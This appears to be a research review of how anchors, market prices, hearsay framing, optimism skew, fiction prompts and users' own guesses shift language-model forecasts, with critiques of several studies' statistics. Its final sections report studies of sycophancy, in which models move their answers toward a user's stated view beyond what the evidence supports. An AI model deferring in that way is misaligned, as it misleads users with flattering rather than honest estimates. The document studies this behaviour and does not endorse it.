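Every prompt in the earnings test included the analysts' consensus from before the filing: the number of forecasts and their average, median and spread. In the direct version, the model gave its own earnings figure and could depart from the consensus if the report supported a change. In the anchored version, the model gave only an adjustment between −3 and +3, which the researchers added to the analysts' average. If the average was $1.00 and the model answered −0.05, its forecast was $0.95. The researchers instructed the model to keep the adjustment close to zero unless the report contained strong evidence.

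Both versions therefore include the anchor, so the experiment has no control condition. It measures the effect of building a forecast on the consensus, compared with only having the consensus in the prompt.

| Average over the 13 models | Direct forecast | Adjustment to the consensus |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forecasts inside the analysts' range | 41.1% | 59.5% |
| Average percentile among the analysts | 43.4 | 54.3 |
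| Lowest and highest model on that percentile | 36.6 and 49.3 | 29.5 and 75.3 |

The anchored forecasts looked more like analysts' forecasts but were less accurate. Their mean absolute error, the average distance from the reported earnings, was 10.798 higher.

### What the 10.798 can mean

Wang and colleagues give no unit for this figure, but they define the error as the absolute difference between forecast and reported earnings per share, so the unit is dollars per share. The increase is very large, since many companies earn only a dollar or two per share in a quarter.

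It is also hard to reconcile with the limit on adjustments. An adjustment of at most $3 can't leave a forecast more than $3 further from the truth than the analysts' average was. So the anchored forecasts could be $10.80 worse than the direct ones only if the direct forecasts beat the analysts' average by at least $7.80 on average. Yet even the strongest models' direct forecasts beat the median analyst only about 40–43% of the time.

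A few extreme cases could explain this. If the consensus for some companies was in the wrong units, every anchored forecast would contain the same mistake, while a model forecasting directly could ignore an absurd number. Some models may also have exceeded the limit, since the paper mentions no step that enforces it. The reported t-value implies that the increase had a standard deviation of only about 4 across the 13 models, which fits a fault in the shared data better than occasional wild answers. Either way, 10.798 is a poor guide to the typical company. Anchored forecasts beat the median analyst 1.2 percentage points more often than direct forecasts did, a difference that chance could easily explain, so typical accuracy may hardly have changed.

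### More like the analysts and less accurate

A forecast can move closer to the analysts' forecasts and become less accurate when the analysts are all wrong in the same direction. Suppose their forecasts run from $0.90 to $1.10, the new report mentions a sharp fall in orders, and the company goes on to earn $0.70. A direct forecast of $0.80 is outside the analysts' range but off by only 10 cents, while an anchored forecast of $0.95 is inside the range and off by 25 cents. The share of forecasts inside the range measures only similarity to the analysts' forecasts, because it doesn't use the reported earnings.

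Large errors also affect the two measures differently. If anchoring moves 99 forecasts one cent closer to the truth and one forecast $10 further away, the average error rises by 9 cents even though nearly every forecast improved. With anchoring, the share of forecasts that beat the best analyst also fell by 7.4 percentage points. A forecast near the middle of a group is less likely to be the closest to the truth.

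The models' average percentiles were further apart with anchoring, which is surprising because the models all started from the same number. One reason may be that analysts' forecasts tend to be close together. If ten analysts' forecasts range from $0.98 to $1.02 and average $1.00, a model that forecasts $1.03 ranks above all of them and a model that forecasts $0.97 ranks below all of them, though the two forecasts are only 6 cents apart. The percentile also counts analysts whose forecasts equal the model's as below it, so a model that repeats a lone analyst's figure gets a percentile of 100. The models may therefore have disagreed less in dollars than these percentiles suggest.

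Wang and colleagues did compare prompts with and without the analysts' figures on another task, ranking companies by their stock returns after the filing. Adding the figures to the report lowered the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings by only 0.0003. Share prices probably reflected the analysts' forecasts already, so the result is little evidence of whether the figures help a model predict earnings.

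### What copying the market price scores on ForecastBench

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 55 cents implies a probability of about 55%. Half the questions in each ForecastBench round come from prediction markets and similar forecasting sites. The benchmark records the price or crowd forecast when it compiles the questions, ten days before forecasts are due, and some prompts include that figure.

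*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) originally scored unresolved market questions against the platform's latest crowd forecast. A model that copied the price would score well whenever the price barely moved, whether or not the market was right. The analyses below use only resolved questions.

The pseudonymous author Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what a forecaster would score by submitting the price unchanged. ForecastBench reports a Brier Index, on which Epoch AI, a research institute, describes 100% as perfect and 50% as an uninformed guess. For market questions,

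$$\text{index} = 100\left(1-\sqrt{B-M+C}\right).$$

*B* is the forecaster's average Brier score, and *M* is the market's average on the same questions, using prices on the day forecasts were due. *C*, the market's average over the whole pool of questions, was 0.0769 on 11 August 2026. Subtracting *M* stops forecasters from gaining an advantage by answering easier questions.

Submitting the due-date price makes *B* equal to *M*, which gives an index of 72.26. The price in the prompt is ten days older and its Brier score is about 0.0076 worse, so copying it gives an index of 70.93.

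| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---:|
| ForecastBench's own model runs without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price in the prompt | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.93 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Median superforecaster forecast | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Adding the price to the prompt greatly improved the models' forecasts, and 29 of 30 paired runs scored higher with it. The models would have done better still by repeating the price exactly, so their departures from it made the forecasts worse on average. Bastani and colleagues point out that a model with web access could do even better by looking up a newer price.

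The scores for copying change as new questions resolve. Copying the due-date price would have earned 76.31 in April 2026 but less than 74 in August, so a score of 74 was worse than copying in April and better in August.

### How solid the count of 442 is

Dominus tested 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each and reports that 442 scored significantly worse than the price they had seen. Dominus resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times to get a confidence interval for *B* − *M*, then used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. No entry was significantly better than the market after this correction.

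The number of significantly worse entries rose from 437 to 442 after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, although a correction normally removes results. This may not be a mistake. The first count uses a two-sided 95% interval, which puts 2.5% of chance results on each side. Benjamini–Hochberg sets a looser threshold when most results are significant. If Dominus used one-sided p-values, the threshold here would be about 4.2%, which could add a few entries.

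A more serious problem is that the test takes *M* from the due-date price, which is ten days newer and more accurate than the price in the prompt. An entry that copied the older price exactly would be about 0.0076 worse than *M* on average, and with enough questions it would count among the 442. The description "worse than the price they were shown" therefore overstates the result, as Dominus's explanation of the two prices makes clear.

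The 527 entries may also include some from models that were not given a market price. ForecastBench runs its own models both with and without the price, and Dominus mentions excluding only reference and dummy models. The total is nearly twice the 273 entries on the tournament leaderboard.

A simpler count compares that leaderboard's entries with the right price, the one in the prompt. Copying that price scores 70.93, and 204 of the 273 entries scored no higher. Counting the entries that scored no higher than the due-date price gives 239, so 35 entries beat the older price but not the newer one. This count has no significance test, so some entries with scores near 70.93 could be on the wrong side by chance, but it suggests that about three quarters of the entries added nothing to the price in the prompt.

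Only Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were better than the market before the correction, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is weaker for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out for ranking high on much of the same data. The superforecasters' result rests on 57 questions from one round in July 2024. The institute plans a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

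A model that scores about as well as the market price may not have copied the price it was shown. It could have found a newer price online or reached a similar forecast independently.

### Whether the models know anything the market doesn't

A model that moves its forecast towards a market price might discard useful information of its own. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, the company Vaticinus Research checked for this in ForecastBench data. It compared 46 pairs of model runs from July 2024 that differed only in whether the prompt included the price. Including the price typically brought forecasts 7.7 percentage points closer to the market and improved the Brier score by 0.033. Forecasts moved closer to the market and Brier scores improved in all 17 model families.

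Vaticinus then predicted the outcomes from the price alone and again from the price plus the model's forecast. If the second prediction is better, the model's forecast contains information that the price lacks. The improvement was close to zero whether or not the model had seen the price, so these models apparently had very little information of their own to lose by following the market.

The same measure stayed near zero across 25 rounds up to May 2026, for models from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 series. The average improvement was 0.0012 nats (a unit based on natural logarithms) per question, equivalent to raising the probability of the correct answer from 70% to 70.1%. The superforecasters' improvement was about 0.09 nats, or from 70% to 76.6%, though again in just one round. Outside teams' systems that could search for information did slightly better than ForecastBench's own model runs, but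 that advantage depended heavily on a single round. Vaticinus also develops forecasting systems.

### Words in earnings calls

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, told OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which made all the forecasts, to start from the market price. They used 856 markets on the exchange Kalshi about whether a company would mention a certain word in its next earnings call, such as whether Apple would mention "streaming". The calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, took place between April and December 2025.

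The model received the transcript of the company's previous call and up to 100 news items. In one version, the prompt also included the market price from a week before the call, without comment. In another, which Kim and colleagues call market-conditioned prompting, the model had to decide whether the price was too high, too low or fair. They told the model that the price was traders' collective expectation and that the market was "often right", and advised it to lean towards the price when uncertain.

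| Source of the forecast | Brier score |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.1 with the question only | 0.2635 |
| With the transcript and news | 0.1991 |
| With the transcript, news and price | 0.1674 |
| With the same material and the instruction to start from the price | 0.1470 |
| Market price alone | 0.1402 |
| 70% market price, 30% the instructed forecast | 0.1392 |

The Brier score improved by 0.020 when the prompt told the model to start from the market price, though other differences in wording may have contributed. That prompt also told the model to be calibrated, while the plain prompt required a yes-or-no prediction before the probability. A model that has already answered "yes" may be less likely to give a probability as close to even as 52%.

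Even with the instruction, GPT-5.1 was less accurate than the price alone. Kim and colleagues argue that the model was more useful when traders were unsure. When the market price was between 50% and 60% and the model's forecast was below 50%, the model was closer to the outcome in 17 of 30 cases. Chance alone would produce 17 or more about 29% of the time, so this is very weak evidence. When the price was outside the 50–70% range and the model and the market pointed to different outcomes, the market was closer in 26 of 32 cases.

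The mixture of price and model did slightly better than the price alone. Kim and colleagues give 0.1441 for the price in one sentence, but two of their tables give 0.1402, which makes the mixture's lead only 0.0010. They report no significance test. They chose the 70% weight on a separate part of the data but don't make clear whether the final scores exclude it. GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, so many of the calls fail the stricter test of taking place after the model's release. In *AIA Forecaster*, combining the system with the market also did better than the market alone.

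### Calculating the best weight from outcomes

Known outcomes make it possible to calculate how far a model should have moved. As before, *b* is the model's baseline, *A* the stated figure and *w* the weight on it. If *y* is the outcome, the model's squared error on one question is

$$(1-w)(b-y)^2 + w(A-y)^2 - w(1-w)(A-b)^2.$$

Averaging over questions replaces the three squares with the model's own Brier score $B_b$, the figure's Brier score $B_A$ and the average squared distance *D* between the two forecasts. The average error is smallest at

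$$w^* = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{B_b-B_A}{2D}.$$

This calculation needs no assumptions about the spread or correlation of errors, unlike the earlier optimal-weight formula. If the result is above 1, the model should copy the figure.

Suppose a model's unanchored forecasts have a Brier score of 0.20, an analyst's have 0.17, and *D* is 0.04. The best weight on the analyst is 0.875. A model that gives the analyst a weight of 0.40 improves its score to 0.178, but it would have scored 0.170 by copying the analyst. A researcher who measured only the shift would find a weight of 0.40 and might call it anchoring bias, even though the model moved less than half as far as it should have.

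An evaluation should therefore compare the anchored forecasts with both the model's own baseline and the figure itself. ForecastBench's models and GPT-5.1 in the Kalshi study beat their own baselines but not the figures they were shown. A third comparison, with the best fixed weighted average of baseline and figure, shows whether the model did better than a simple averaging rule.

The Kalshi scores also allow this calculation in reverse. Here *b* is the instructed forecast, which the price had already influenced, and *w* is the extra weight on the price in the mixture. The three scores imply that *D* is about 0.0145, so the instructed forecasts typically differed from the price by about 12 percentage points. The best extra weight on the price is then about 0.73, close to the 0.7 that Kim and colleagues chose. Even at that weight, the mixture would score only about 0.001 better than the price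 alone.

Improvements this small are hard to confirm. If the markets were independent, the standard error of the difference between the mixture and the price would be roughly 0.0009, about as large as the difference. An advantage of 0.001 would need around 2,800 markets to reach the usual significance threshold. The real standard error is probably larger, because the 856 markets come from only 70 earnings calls and one unexpected topic can decide several markets at once.

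## Changing the wording: hearsay, optimism and fiction

A model's estimate can move towards a market price it is given. A change of wording can also shift the estimate, even when it adds no number, and in both cases the shift may or may not be a mistake.

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models the same information either as something they had learned or as something somebody had said. The questions were about everyday scenes, not future events.

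### Learned or heard from someone

Each question has a short description of a scene and a statement that may be true of it. The dataset also supplies a sentence that makes the statement more likely and another that makes it less likely. In an invented example, the scene is a woman in a suit running along a station platform, and the statement is that she is late for a train. "The doors of a train are closing" makes the statement more likely, and "A film crew is following her" makes it less likely.

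The prompt introduces the extra sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Another version leaves the sentence out to measure the model's prior, or its estimate before the new information. Every version runs in a separate session.

Jhang's directional-movement score is the average distance that the estimate moves in the expected direction. If $p_0$ is the prior, and $p_S$ and $p_W$ are the estimates after the supporting and undermining sentences,

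$$s=\frac{(p_S-p_0)+(p_0-p_W)}{2}=\frac{p_S-p_W}{2}.$$

Suppose a model starts at 60%, answers 85% after learning about the closing doors and 30% after learning about the film crew. Its score is the average of the two moves, 25 and 30 points, which is 27.5. If it answers 80% and 40% when told only that someone said these things, its score is 20. The prior cancels out, so random variation in it doesn't affect the score.

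Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings and means of access. When the models had "learned" the sentence, the average movement ranged from 16.1 to 28.9 points. Hearsay reduced the average movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 configurations. For gpt-oss-120b, the reduction was only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance, and Qwen3.5-4B moved slightly more under hearsay.

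The table covers the seven configurations for which Jhang compares the rate of moves in the wrong direction.

| Model | Movement, learned | Movement, hearsay | Wrong direction, learned | Wrong direction, hearsay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.3 | 19.9 | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 26.6 | 22.5 | 6.2% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 28.3 | 24.2 | 5.0% | 7.9% |
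| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 16.7 | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 16.6 | 14.6% | 17.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.3% | 22.1% |

### How much hearsay should count

Shifting a forecast less after hearsay than after a stated fact is usually sensible, because the speaker may be wrong. The two prompts differ slightly in content, so the difference between the resulting forecasts is not strictly a framing effect. If anything, the forecasts of models that barely distinguished hearsay from fact are harder to justify.

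Probability theory gives the right discount under one assumption, that the remark matters only because it changes how likely the extra sentence is to be true. Let *q* be the probability that the sentence is true before anyone mentions it, and *c* the probability after someone does. Then

$$\frac{\text{shift after hearsay}}{\text{shift after learning it for certain}}=\frac{c-q}{1-q}.$$

If the chance of a film crew is 20% at first and 80% once someone mentions it, hearing about it should have 75% of the effect of knowing it for certain. For gpt-6.1-sol the figure was 79% on average. That would be about right if a typical claim were 20% likely at first and 83% likely once someone made it, but too high if such claims are often false. Jhang didn't ask the models for either probability. Asking for both would show whether each model's discount for hearsay matches the probabilities it gives.

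Even then, the study couldn't show how far a model should move after learning something for certain. The dataset records only whether a sentence makes the statement more or less likely, and nobody collected people's probabilities for the same prompts, so an average movement of 25 points could be too large or too small. The comparison also has only two wordings, and "you learned" suggests that the sentence is true.

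### Moves in the wrong direction

The rise in wrong-direction moves looks like evidence that the models do more than discount hearsay, since cutting every shift by a fifth would never reverse one. Jhang suggests that "someone said" may imply doubt, as it sometimes does in conversation. If so, *c* in the formula above would be lower than *q*, and the reversal would be correct.

Random variation could also produce some of the rise. If a sentence moves the estimate by 5 points on average, and the standard deviation between sessions is 5 points, the estimate will move the wrong way about 16% of the time. If hearsay reduces the average shift to 4 points, the rate rises to 21%, even though the average shift is still in the right direction. Many of the reversals were small. After learned sentences, 45% to 77% of them were 10 points or less, depending on the configuration.

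Some of the "wrong" moves may not be wrong, because people who checked the dataset for its creators judged about 8.9% of the undermining sentences to be supporting ones. This could explain many of the strongest models' reversals, but not the increase under hearsay, since both versions use the same sentences.

Noise is a less convincing explanation for the largest reversals. One scene shows two college football players in a game, and the undermining sentence claims that the players are all 10 years old. Google's Gemma 4 26B gave the statement 80% at first, 0% when the players' age was presented as something learned, and 100% when it was presented as hearsay. Dismissing the age claim as absurd would justify staying at 80%, but not rising to 100%.

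Hearsay also affected supporting and undermining sentences differently. For gpt-6.1-sol, supporting sentences lost about 10% of their effect and undermining ones about 33%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed a similar imbalance. For OLMo-2-7B the imbalance was reversed, with supporting sentences losing two thirds of their effect and undermining ones losing none. Jhang noticed this pattern only after seeing the results and didn't test it formally, but it suggests that a single average can hide different responses to the same words.

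### Success rates and failure rates

A strict test of framing needs two prompts with exactly the same content. Jhang built such prompts for the November 2026 study that also compared a random generator with a reliable source. The prompts are arithmetic problems with known answers, not forecasts.

In the basic design, 60% of people belong to group A and 40% to group B. The model estimates the overall chance of success twice, once from a prompt that gives each group's success rate and once from a prompt that gives each group's failure rate. If the success rates are 55% and 25%, the correct answer is 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 25, or 43%. It is still 43% when the prompt gives the matching failure rates of 45% and 75%. The framing gap is the absolute difference between the model's two answers.

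In the main test, four models without a separate reasoning stage each answered eight pairs of problems in several formats. The table gives averages across the models, in percentage points.

| Answer format | Average error | Framing gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| One number | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Worked arithmetic, then one number | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Five estimates without weights | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Five estimates with weights | 2.13 | 4.04 |

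Almost all of the 9.22-point gap must have come from one model, Gemma 4 26B. Asking it for five weighted estimates instead of a single number reduced its average error by 31.5 points, so its error with a single number was at least that large. Since the average error over all four models was only 7.89 points, the other three had almost none. Models that answer both versions correctly can't have a gap, so Gemma's must have been about 37 points.

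The failure version requires an extra step, subtracting from 100, and a model that skips it will answer 57% instead of 43% in the example above. Gemma may not have made this mistake, but the gap disappeared when the models worked through the arithmetic. The gap therefore seems to come from the wording's effect on the calculation rather than from a settled preference for good news.

An earlier exploratory test also fits this explanation. Jhang asked five models to answer similar problems on unusual scales, such as 0 to 13, which adds another conversion. When the models gave a single number, the gap was zero for gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before answering, and between 6.9 and 21.9 percentage points for the other four. A template that made the models write a starting value, an adjustment and a final answer cut the gap from 21.9 to 11.4 points for a Nemotron model from Nvidia but raised it from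 13.1 to 32.6 for GPT-4o-mini.

A format that reduces a framing gap can also make a model less responsive to evidence. In the hearsay study, Jhang found that asking for five weighted estimates reduced the shift in OLMo-2-7B's forecasts after learned sentences from 20.0 to 6.3 points. A remedy for framing should therefore also be tested with information that ought to change the answer.

### Good outcomes and bad outcomes

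Most forecasts can't be calculated from rates in the prompt. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) used 60 invented scenarios in areas such as business, health and study. Like real forecasting questions, the scenarios involve uncertain outcomes, but no real event will show whether an estimate was right.

Each scenario has a favourable and an unfavourable version with minimal changes in wording. One asks for the probability that a person passes an exam, for example, and the other for the probability that the person does not pass. The two answers should add up to 100%. The skew measures how far they depart from that:

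$$\text{skew}=P_{\text{good}}-(100-P_{\text{bad}})=P_{\text{good}}+P_{\text{bad}}-100.$$

A model that gives a 60% chance of passing and a 50% chance of not passing has a skew of +10 points. Cho and Koshiyama call a model optimistic if its average skew is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. Fourteen of the 16 models they tested were optimistic, with averages from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. GPT-5.4 scored +10.0. The two pessimistic models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7. Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1.

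The formula doesn't fully support these labels. It treats the two probabilities identically, so a positive skew means only that they add up to more than 100%. A model that gave every student a 90% chance of passing and a 10% chance of failing would score zero, even if half of them failed. Cho and Koshiyama mention a start-up with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Its skew of −15 would count as pessimism.

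On average, GPT-5.4-mini gave about 57% to good outcomes and 56% to bad ones, so it overestimated whichever outcome the prompt named, at least relative to the other answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave about 43% and 49%, so by the same standard it underestimated the named outcome. Both are clear framing effects, but neither measures how hopeful the model is compared with reality.

### When a stated rate removes the effect

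Cho and Koshiyama also wrote 15 control questions that state the relevant rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%. Every model repeated the stated value, and the skew fell to zero. Here the number in the prompt corrected a framing effect instead of distorting the estimate.

The control questions are an imperfect comparison because they differed from the main scenarios in more than the added rate. They also made the task much easier, since the model could copy the stated rate or subtract it from 100. A false rate would remove the skew as effectively as a true one. If the true acceptance rate were 60%, a model told 25% would answer 25% and 75%, which add up to 100% but are each off by 35 points.

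An analyst's figure could have the same effect. Suppose a model gives a project a 55% chance of success and a 55% chance of failure. If it is told that an analyst puts success at 40%, it might answer 40% and 60%. The framing effect would disappear because the model had fully adopted the anchor. Whether the forecasts improved would depend on how accurate the analyst's figure was.

A rate for one named outcome indicates which probability should be high and which low. The "around 70%" in the stock experiment didn't indicate this, and both it and the optimistic note made the forecasts less coherent.

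Both studies tested GPT-OSS-120B, so their results can be roughly compared. Its skew of +6.3 in *OptimismBench* means that a bettor could make a sure profit of at least 3 cents per dollar staked on an average pair of answers. On the stock questions without a note, the sure profit was about 0.2 cents per dollar. The stock prompts included 60 past returns, which gave the model much more to calculate a probability from than the invented scenarios did.

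### Other changes to the scenarios

Translation changes the words but is meant to preserve the content, and it affected the skew less than the choice of model did. Cho and Koshiyama compared 17 models in six languages. The skew had a standard deviation of 7.2 points between models in the same language and 1.5 points between languages for the same model.

A warning in the prompt had a limited effect. When Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic, its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%, which they interpret as removing about a third of its bias. But lowering an estimate doesn't necessarily reduce a framing effect. If a warning lowers the estimated chance of success by 4 points and raises the estimated chance of failure by 4, the skew stays the same.

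The effect also depends on post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after this stage. The skew fell by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five pairs of Qwen models and rose by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four pairs of Llama models. Some of the Llama models often gave unreadable answers before post-training, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but post-training clearly doesn't change the skew in the same direction in every model family.

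Adding a sentence of background moved estimates much more than these changes in wording. GPT-5.4's estimates differed by 20.5 points, and Claude Sonnet's by 25.8, depending on whether, for instance, a founder had ten years of industry experience or had never run a start-up. Experience is relevant to a start-up's chances, so this is a response to evidence, not a framing effect.

### Forecasts inside a story

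A user can also ask for a forecast as part of a story. For example, they might ask for a scene in which two economists discuss a possible interest-rate cut and one gives its probability, instead of asking for the probability directly. The question about the world is the same, but the model also has to write fiction.

In 2025 Janna Lu compared direct and fictional prompts on real forecasting questions and found that the fictional ones lowered accuracy. This is stronger evidence of harm than a skew in the forecasts would be, because accuracy is measured against known outcomes. The comparison doesn't show why accuracy fell. The model may choose a number that suits a character, give higher probabilities to events that make a better story, or settle on one outcome early in the scene and then give a probability that fits it.

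Asking for the probabilities of the event and its complement in separate scenes would help distinguish these explanations. If both probabilities rose, the story would be inflating whichever outcome the prompt named. If they still added up to 100% but were further from 50%, the story would be making the model more confident.

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison with models released in 2026. The loss of accuracy may be smaller for newer models that reason before writing, because they could work out a forecast first and then put it into the scene.

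## When the figure comes from the user: anchoring and sycophancy

People who ask a model for a forecast often mention their own guess. Suppose a user adds "I'd put this at 60%" and the model's estimate rises from 30% to 45%. We can't tell from this shift alone whether the model was anchored by the number or deferred to the user. If it was anchored, the number would have raised the estimate whoever supplied it. If it deferred, it would also have raised its estimate for a user who said "I'm fairly sure this will happen" and gave no number.

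### Four prompts that separate the explanations

An experimenter can keep the figure the same and change who supports it. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a model with a baseline of 30%.

| Sentence added to the question | If only the number matters | If only the user's opinion matters |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd put this at 60%." | Estimate rises | Estimate rises |
| "Someone I've never met puts this at 60%." | Rises equally | No change |
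| "A slot machine has just stopped at 60%." | Rises equally | No change |
| "Someone I've never met puts this at 60%, which I think is far too high." | Rises equally | No change, or a fall |

A sensible forecaster would fit neither column, because opinions can be evidence. It would ignore the slot machine's figure and move towards the user's or the stranger's according to how much each person seemed to know. The prompts should therefore describe the user and the stranger as equally well informed, so that any extra movement towards the user's figure is sycophancy.

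Suppose the model answers 30% when given no figure, 32% after the slot machine's number, 40% after the stranger's guess and 45% after the user's. If the effects simply add up, the number alone accounts for 2 points, the stranger's credibility for 8, and extra deference to the user for 5. If the model answers 34% when the user rejects the stranger's figure, the user's disagreement removed 6 of the 10 points the stranger added. Part of that reduction is reasonable, since the user's doubts are evidence too.

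A user who passes on a stranger's estimate without comment may seem to agree with it, which is why the version with the rejected figure is useful. The stock experiment had no matching note from a stranger to compare with the gut-feeling note, so it couldn't separate the effect of the number from deference to the user.

### Where sycophancy comes from and how to measure it

The usual explanation for sycophancy, a shift towards the user's view that the evidence doesn't justify, is preference training. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that this preference model scores highly. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) cites 2023 work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, which found that both people and preference models gave higher ratings to answers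 that affirmed the user's view. Training on such ratings rewards agreement even when the user is wrong.

Early tests counted how often a model changed its answer after a user disagreed, which treats every change as a fault. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, instead compare the change with Bayes' rule. They ask a model how likely an outcome *X* is before any evidence, then how likely the evidence *E* would be if *X* happened and if it didn't. These answers determine what the model should believe after learning *E*:

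$$P^*(X\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E\mid X)\,P(X)+P(E\mid \text{not }X)\,(1-P(X))}.$$

For example, a model might give a negotiation a 30% chance of ending in a deal. If it assigns the buyer's latest concession a probability of 80% when a deal follows and 40% otherwise, its estimate after the concession should be 0.24/(0.24 + 0.28), or 46%. This standard is calculated from the model's own probabilities, so it can be applied without knowing how the negotiation ended.

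Atwell and colleagues then ask for the estimate in three ways: with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed person predicting a deal, and with the user predicting a deal. If the answers are 46%, 52% and 61%, the 9-point difference between the last two is the effect of attributing the opinion to the user. This design covers two of the four prompts above, though with a prediction instead of a number. It also assumes that the user's opinion and the unnamed person's deserve equal weight. Someone asking about their own negotiation may know more than a bystander, in which case some of the 9-point difference is justified.

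Atwell and colleagues found clear shifts of this kind across several models and three tasks, one of which was forecasting how conversations would end. The shifts mostly increased error in models that already overreacted to evidence, but could reduce it in models that underreacted. For example, if the right answer is 46% and a model answers 38%, moving to 44% to agree with the user makes its answer more accurate, though agreeing with the user is a bad reason to move.

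### Users who are wrong, and users who are unsure

How much deferring to the user reduces a model's accuracy depends on how often the user is right. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2025), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this on 800 forecasts of how partial conversations would end and 3,900 questions with fixed answers. The user suggested an answer but said they were curious to hear the model's thoughts. Each model answered every question once with a correct suggestion and once with a random incorrect one.

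The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, compared with no suggestion. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how often a user would have to be right for the gains to balance the losses.

| Model and task | User always wrong | User always right | Break-even |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B, conversations | −45.4 | +31.2 | 59% |
| Mistral 7B, conversations | −39.2 | +41.8 | 48% |
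| Mixtral 8x22B, conversations | −38.5 | +28.9 | 57% |
| Qwen2 72B, conversations | −21.0 | +18.0 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed answers | −16.4 | +19.9 | 45% |
| Mixtral 8x22B, fixed answers | −6.8 | +30.1 | 19% |
| Gemma2 9B, fixed answers | −19.7 | +30.2 | 40% |

Wrong suggestions harmed forecasts much more than answers about fixed facts. Sicilia and colleagues suspect this is because how a conversation ends depends partly on chance. The number of options may also matter. Some of the fixed-answer questions had ten options, so a random wrong suggestion was often easy to dismiss, whereas a negotiation has only two possible outcomes, a deal or no deal.

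In some prompts the user also claimed to be about 80% or 20% sure, but this made little difference to the models. When the suggestion about a conversation was wrong, Qwen2's accuracy fell by 20.2 points if the user was 80% sure and by 17.4 points if the user was 20% sure. Mixtral's fell by 36.3 and 35.3 points, and Mistral's fell slightly more when the user was less confident. If there are only two possible outcomes, a user who is 20% sure of one is giving the other an 80% chance, so a model that took the stated confidence literally would have moved away from the suggestion.

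Sicilia and colleagues also measured how well a model's stated confidence, or the probabilities it assigns to its own words, can be used to estimate the chance that its answer is right. The Brier score of these estimates improved after users made suggestions about conversations, by 0.12 to 0.13 when the suggestions were always right and by 0.04 to 0.10 when they were always wrong. This improvement could largely be a side effect of the change in accuracy. If a model goes from 60% to 90% correct, the Brier score of an estimate that always equals its average accuracy improves from 0.24 to 0.09, even though the estimate does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

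Another result supports that reading. For conversations, estimates based on word probabilities were at most 1.4% better than always giving the average accuracy. A correction called SyRoUP raised the improvement to between 2% and 7% by accounting for whether the user made a suggestion and how sure they claimed to be. The benefit was much less clear when users' stated confidence didn't match how often they were right.

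A model's reasoning is unlikely to reveal the user's influence. In a sample of Qwen2's written explanations, half of which followed an incorrect suggestion, only 1.5% mentioned relying on what the user had said.

All these models are several generations old. The users suggested answers rather than probabilities, and the same suggestions never came from anyone else. The results therefore show how much following a user hurt the models' performance, but not whether the models would have followed someone else as readily.

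### Advice from another model with a stated accuracy

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* replaces the user's opinion with advice from a fictional language model. The main model tested, Google's Gemma 3 12B, first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt included the advice, which agreed with Gemma, disagreed or gave no answer. The adviser's stated accuracy varied from 50% to 100%. The prompt also either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". The researchers measured Gemma's initial confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, so they knew its starting point even when its answer was hidden from it.

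When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if that answer was visible. Gemma also became more confident after seeing its own answer again, though this gave it no new information.

When the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model, Gemma changed its answer 33.2% of the time, about as often as when no answer was visible (31.3%). Seeing an answer made Gemma less likely to change its own only when the visible answer was labelled as Gemma's, so the effect isn't simply anchoring on whatever answer is in the prompt.

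The overreaction to opposing advice described earlier was measured in runs where the model's first answer was hidden. Opposing advice changed the model's confidence by 2.58 times the ideal amount, compared with 1.095 times for supporting advice. The paper argues that sycophancy alone would exaggerate the effect of both kinds of advice, and that a sycophantic model would not resist advice so strongly when its own answer was visible. It instead proposes two separate tendencies, one to overreact to contradiction and the other to stay consistent with earlier answers.

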